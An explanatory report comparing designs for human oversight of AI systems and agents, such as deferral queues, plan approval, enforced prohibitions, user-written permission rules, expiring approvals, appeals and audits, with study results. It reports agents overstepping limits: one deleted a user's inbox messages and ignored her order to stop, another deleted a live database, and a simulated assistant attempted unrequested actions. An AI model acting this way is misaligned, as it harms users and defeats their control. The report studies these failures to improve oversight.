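Participants were right about 75% of the time with the balanced set and about 65% with the lopsided ones. They did worse on whichever class was more common. For example, they correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced set but only 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. They did better on the rare class, so the drop in overall accuracy came from the many common cases they got wrong.

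Airport screeners are known to have the opposite problem, because they miss dangerous objects they seldom see. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students who become suspicious after answering "B" five times in a row on a multiple-choice exam. Participants in the lopsided groups were more likely to be wrong when they finally switched after a long run of identical answers. This finding was exploratory, and participants had no expertise and received no feedback.

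The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, or designing systems that account for the effect. A company could also add randomly chosen ordinary cases to the queue, which would make it more balanced and provide blind decisions. There is little evidence yet for any of these remedies.

Learning to defer has another weakness as a protection against inherited bias. A model trained on the underwriters' decisions would reject freelancers who changed clients with high confidence, so it would never send those files to a person. Reviewers would see only the cases where the model's confidence was low, and whoever set the confidence threshold would determine which decisions they could correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose instead that the model leave cases where experts consistently agree to the experts and concentrate on the rest. The freelancers' files would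 then go back to the same underwriters who reject them.

### Reviewing plans and setting fixed limits

Asking people to approve a software agent's plan instead of every step may be a more promising way to save their attention, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

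A high rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but they may reject a plan for its style or because they have changed their minds. Researchers could test oversight properly by hiding a harmful step in some plans and counting how many users object. An agent can also depart from its plan once it starts work, so approving a plan protects the user only if something else limits the individual steps.

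Fixed prohibitions can do this if software enforces them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was part of the text the agent read, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. By contrast, when a user restricts an agent to one folder, ordinary software can check every attempt to open a file without interpreting anybody's intentions.

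Bans on broad consequences are harder to enforce, because the software has to identify which tools have those consequences. Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories such as deleting, sending and spending, based on their developers' descriptions. When she simulated a ban on each category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

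Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues studied 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during a task and 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may use. Each click on "always allow" widens those boundaries, and the researchers found no product with a principled way to narrow them. They attribute a July 2025 incident, in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database, to settings that gave it access to live systems during development work.

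Making standing approvals expire would reverse the growth in an agent's permissions. This should add little work for users. Someone with 20 standing approvals that each last a month would face 20 renewals a month, while developers without standing approvals may see that many prompts in an hour. But a person who renews everything by reflex gains no protection, so it may be better to let unused permissions lapse silently and ask the user to renew only those the agent still needs. Neither version appears to have been tested against permanent approvals, so the case for expiry rests on reasoning about how permissions accumulate.

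### When people write their own rules

Yan's main experiment tested whether people are safer when they set the rules themselves. In August 2026 she recruited Americans who didn't work in the software industry and had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, and the analysis covers 113 of the participants. The assistant attempted 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were needed for the tasks the participant had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

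Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
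|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time in seconds, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who approved everything individually (plausible range 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point difference from the group with the model is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

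The rules failed mainly because most of them left each decision to the participant at a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. For private data, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, but just 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known this in advance, so choosing "ask" was understandable.

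It is less clear why they then approved so much more than the other groups. The participants most worried about an action may have banned it and so never seen the prompt, which would raise the approval rate among those who did. That could explain only part of the difference, because even if every automatically blocked or allowed action counted as a refusal, the approval rate would still be 133 out of 245, or 54%, well above the other groups. People may also relax once they have written a rule, though the experiment didn't include a question about this.

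Yan later added participants only to the group that wrote rules, so assignment in the full comparison wasn't completely random. The result was similar among the participants she had assigned at random. The stakes were imaginary, and some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, all 31 participants in the rules group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many travelers would want it to.

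The group with the model also provides evidence about who should have the final say. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so any that went ahead did so because a person overruled the warning. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. A single set of decisions on 18 scripted actions is far too few to estimate how reliable such a model is, but it does show that a good warning has limited value when the person who receives it tends to approve requests.

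### Appeals and outside audits

An appeal lets people reopen decisions that affect them. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary on what reviewers need to be effective: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. An organization can provide these more easily for a few appeals than for every routine decision. The person appealing also often supplies a fact that was missing from the original decision.

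Appeals correct only a small share of wrongful rejections. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 100 people, 20 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 12 of those decisions, leaving 88 people wrongly rejected. The lender can't reliably use the 60% reversal rate to estimate how many unchallenged rejections were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. To estimate that, the lender could have the same reviewers check a random sample of the unchallenged rejections.

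Ideally, reviewers should not know the original decision. The teachers in Goulas's study corrected only about half the error in a harsh grade they could see, and an appeals officer who sees that an application was rejected may be just as reluctant to change the result. The lender could mix appealed files with new applications and hide the earlier decision, but this wouldn't work if the applicant's objection reveals that decision.

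Successful appeals can also bias training data, even though they correct mistakes, because they tend to come from people with the time, confidence and knowledge to appeal. If engineers correct only those labels, the next model will learn to be more generous to applicants who resemble the people who appealed, and those who did not appeal will gain nothing.

An outside auditor can look for patterns that individual applicants wouldn't notice and approvers may share. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI system's work after the system reaches the market. If roughly half of applicants are approved, sampling 400 files from each of two groups gives a standard error of about 3.5 points on the difference in approval rates. An audit of that size could easily miss a 3-point gap, though a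 10-point gap would stand out.

The best evidence for audits comes from documented cases. Outside investigators measured the penalties in the St George's program and described how Croydon's visa office favored decisions that matched the rating. But they arrived late; the St George's program had been screening every applicant for about four years before Collier happened to walk past the office. No controlled study has compared similar organizations with and without audits, so it is hard to say how much bias audits prevent.

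Auditors also depend on the records an organization has kept. To estimate how much weight reviewers give a model's advice, they need some decisions that reviewers made without seeing it. To judge rejected applicants fairly, they need outcomes for some similar people, which an employer or lender can get by deliberately accepting some applicants it would normally reject. A regulator that wants useful audits therefore has to require these records years in advance.

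### The designs compared

The ratings in the table are for the strength of the evidence that each design limits the problem listed beside it. The evidence for a design's other supposed benefits may be much stronger or weaker.

| Design | Problem it limits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording whether the reviewer saw the advice | Mistaking the model's influence for independent agreement | Good evidence of the problem from a large experiment; the record itself corrects nothing |
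| Blind decisions in a random share of cases | Growth of bias through retraining | Strong in theory; no long field trial |
| Learning from experts where they agree | Missing or overly narrow outcome labels | Moderate: one real dataset and simulations; fails when all the experts share a firm bias |
| Committing to a view first | Loss of independent training data | Moderate: first answers held up in a small trial, but can drift with long use |
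| Committing to a view first | Deference in the final decision | No benefit in the heart-sound trial |
| Planted errors | Undetected carelessness or deference | Good as a measurement; little evidence that they make reviewers more careful |
| Passing difficult cases to people | Overload and unreliable automatic decisions | Mixed: better automatic results, but lopsided queues can reduce people's accuracy |
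| Reviewing plans | Approval fatigue | Weak: high rejection rates, but no test with planted dangers |
| Enforced prohibitions | Dangerous actions that a tired user would approve | Good for simple limits such as folders; weaker for broad categories |
| User-written rules | Loss of the user's authority over an agent | Unfavorable in one simulated study, mainly because users chose "ask" |
| Expiring approvals | Permissions that only grow | Untested |
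| Appeals | Individual wrongful rejections | Plausible, but limited to people who appeal |
| Outside audits | Bias shared by approvers and the model | Documented successes, often late; no controlled comparison |
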